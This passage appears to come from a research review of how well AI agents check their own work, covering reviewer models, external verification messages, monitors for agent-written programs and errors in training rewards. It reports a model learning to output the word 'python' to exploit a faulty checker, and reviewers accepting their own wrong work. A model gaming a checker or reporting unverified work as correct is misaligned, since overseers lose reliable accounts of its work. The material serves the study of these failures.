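Having a second agent review the work did not solve the problem. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 2,180 pieces of finished work without telling it who the author was. Half of the pieces were wrong, and each wrong piece had a correct counterpart by the same author for the same request. The reviewers were right 53% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Seven of them accepted at least 77% of the wrong work, while the three GPT models rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct work. These mistakes were difficult to catch, because their authors had already missed them, so reviewers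 would probably do better on mistakes in general.

The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong work but only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong work. One would expect this if a reviewer tends to repeat its own misreadings. But the GPT models were also more likely to accept their own correct work, so they may simply favour code written in their own style.

### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta then added an external check. Whenever one of the first 19 requests left a hidden test failing, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. The share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. In a related experiment, after an agent repaired a mistake, the next request failed no more often than after verified work. Starting a new conversation on the same faulty code without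 the message did not help.

As with decoupled feedback, the information reaches the agent by a route that its mistake does not affect. The agent in the car-park example would learn that its code was wrong even though its tests had passed, which is a reason to reread the request. It would still have to find the misreading, and in these experiments more than half of the mistakes that agents had missed remained after one attempt at repair. When the message also named the failing tests, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 46% of their mistakes instead of 30%. With only the bare message, they needed about three rounds to reach the same rate.

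Repairs also did some damage, raising the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked by 3 to 9 points. When Cuadron and Gupta raised false alarms by rejecting correct work at random, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra kept it working about 98% of the time. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of the true alarms.

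### Why "error" is more reliable than "no error"

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Ten models each attempted 89 tasks three times. Language models read the record of each attempt, marked when the agent first had a complete solution, and judged whether its next round of checking found an error. The researchers then rebuilt the solution as it stood at that point and ran the task's official grader on it.

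The agents checked 99.5% of their first solutions. When the check found an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. When it found none, the solution was right only 52% of the time. The difference follows from three other averages: 32% of first solutions were correct, the checks caught 61% of the wrong ones, and they passed 90% of the correct ones. For 100 typical solutions, this gives:

| | Check found an error | Check found no error |
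|---|---|---|
| 68 wrong solutions | 42 | 26 |
| 32 correct solutions | 3 | 29 |

A finding of "error" is therefore right in 42 cases out of 45, and a finding of "no error" in 29 out of 55.

Part of the explanation is that one failed check can show that a solution is wrong, while a passed check covers only what it tested. Luo and colleagues counted even a narrow check as a pass, such as confirming that a file existed. The rest of the explanation is how often the agents' initial solutions were wrong. If 80 of the 100 solutions had been correct and the checks equally good, "no error" would have been right 90% of the time and "error" 61%. The stronger models fit this pattern. Initial solutions from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right about half the time, and their "no error" findings were right 64% and 67% of the time.

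Self-checking still raised the share of correct solutions from 32% to 57%, although agents repaired only about half of the errors they found. Luo and colleagues also trained three smaller models to check better. Each smaller model produced a solution, a stronger model checked and repaired it, and the researchers kept only the attempts that the official grader passed. Training on these examples raised the smaller models' success rates by 10 to 17 points. Training thus used the grader's outside information to improve checks that the models later ran without the grader.

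### Checks that stay silent after a change

Agents also write programs that run without a model monitoring them. When such a program stops working, it needs a way to call the agent back. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write programs that play Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers. They told Codex to include checks on the assumptions behind each program. They then changed the game in ways Codex had not seen, while making sure rescues were still possible. They counted a program as failed if it kept less than half of its original performance.

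One program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. After a change made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check had nothing to test. It never reported a problem, although rescues had fallen to zero and the game's record contained the evidence.

The table compares three ways of detecting failures. It covers only changes written by sessions that had not seen the programs.

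| Method | Failures missed | Alarms when the program still worked despite a change |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own checks | 59% | 23% |
| General monitor | 3% | 67% |
| Alarm when rescues fall below half the usual number | 5% | 7% |

The general monitor learns the usual range of many statistics from 20 normal games and raises an alarm when one leaves its range. It misses few failures because it reacts to almost any change, harmful or not. Counting rescues works much better, but this rule is close to the definition of failure and requires an outcome that the program can observe. In another task, where a program compiled a daily report and could not tell whether the report was correct, the programs' own checks missed 89% of failures and the general monitor missed 61%.

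Cao and colleagues also asked Codex to write separate monitors for the finished Seaquest programs. The monitors missed 25% to 33% of failures and raised false alarms in 1% to 4% of unchanged games. When the researchers told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number, the monitors caught every failure but raised false alarms in 99.8% of unchanged games. Tracking more quantities gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If it tracks 500, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaving its usual range in a normal game, it will raise one in 99% of normal games.

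Explaining the purpose of the checks worked better. When the instructions said that only a broken check would call the agent back, all 16 new Seaquest programs included a check that rescues were still happening. These programs missed 6% of failures, compared with 69% for new programs written without the explanation, and raised false alarms in 10% of unchanged games. Three open models that received the same explanation for the daily report still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

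The lack of an alarm mattered because Codex could usually fix the problem. In another set of Seaquest failures, 77 had triggered no alarm, and Codex repaired 69 of them without being told what had changed.

### Training on a model's own answers

A mistaken check can do more lasting harm if developers use it in training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards for language models. In the basic method, a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it judges the answer correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose it wrongly accepts a share a of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share b of correct ones. If these errors are random, correct answers earn 1 − b on average and wrong answers earn a, so the advantage of being correct is

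J = 1 − a − b

A checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones has a J of 0.7. A model trained with this checker still learns in the right direction, but usually more slowly. In one experiment, a model scored 72% on a mathematics test even though researchers had reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct.

The $9 test makes a different kind of error, because it rewards the same wrong program every time. A model can learn to produce whatever such a checker wrongly accepts. Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, trained a model with a checker for arithmetic problems that also accepted answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy was then 0.6%, compared with 86% after training with a correct checker.

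Some developers train a model without an answer key by having it answer each question many times and using the most common answer as the key. Suppose the true answer is 12, and in ten attempts the model answers 15 three times and gives seven other wrong answers once each. The key is wrong, but seven of the ten rewards are still right, because those seven answers are wrong and receive a reward of 0. At the start of one such training run, 37% of the keys and 92% of the rewards were correct.

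Training then makes the answer 15 more common, and more of the rewards become wrong. Once the model answers 15 every time, it always gets full reward, just as it would if 15 were correct, so its answers no longer contain any trace of the error. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

Training on rewards that come from the model itself can work for a while, especially on small sets of problems. One model improved from 13% to 40% on a set of competition mathematics problems. But in a comparison that used a full training set, every such reward eventually led to collapse, within about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

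A little external checking recovered most of the lost performance. Supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Another method accepted the most common answer only if a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, supported it. One model trained this way averaged 35.4% across nine tests, compared with 35.6% when trained with the correct answer to every problem.

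More checking is needed when a model has found an output that the checker wrongly accepts. Egashira and colleagues had to use a correct checker on every second training step to prevent collapse, and the model still produced the word or phrase that the faulty checker had wrongly accepted.

### When a mistaken test is a misspecified reward

Gupta and Joshi distinguish a checker that applies its standard badly from one whose standard is wrong. The $9 test is the second kind because it checks accurately for the wrong fee. If developers train a model on it, the reward is misspecified in the ordinary sense.

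The case is less clear when an agent writes the test for a single task. The test decides which code the agent submits, so it acts as a represented reward. As with the robot in the shower, the agent is mistaken about the true reward, rather than just pursuing a different goal, only if it would correct the test after learning that the code is wrong.

Many failures in BOBA-Bench involve no mistaken standard. A language model classified the first failure in each chain and attributed 44% to edits that broke existing behaviour, 11% to requirements the agent had left out, 11% to wrong logic and 5% to new code that never ran. An agent that accidentally breaks something or adds code that never runs may know what the user wants but be wrong about what its edit does. In that case, its action representation is at fault, and its tests are incomplete but not mistaken. The classification is only a rough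 guide, because two models that labelled the same failures in an earlier round agreed only 55% of the time.

The hidden tests can also be wrong. Another model re-ran 1,733 of the 4,787 failures, mostly ones where the first model had flagged the benchmark as a possible cause, and attributed 795 to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. Other attempts at the same request had passed in nearly all of the 1,733 cases, so the tests were rarely impossible to satisfy. But some agents probably did what the request asked and still failed the tests. If so, the 51% completion rate is somewhat too low.
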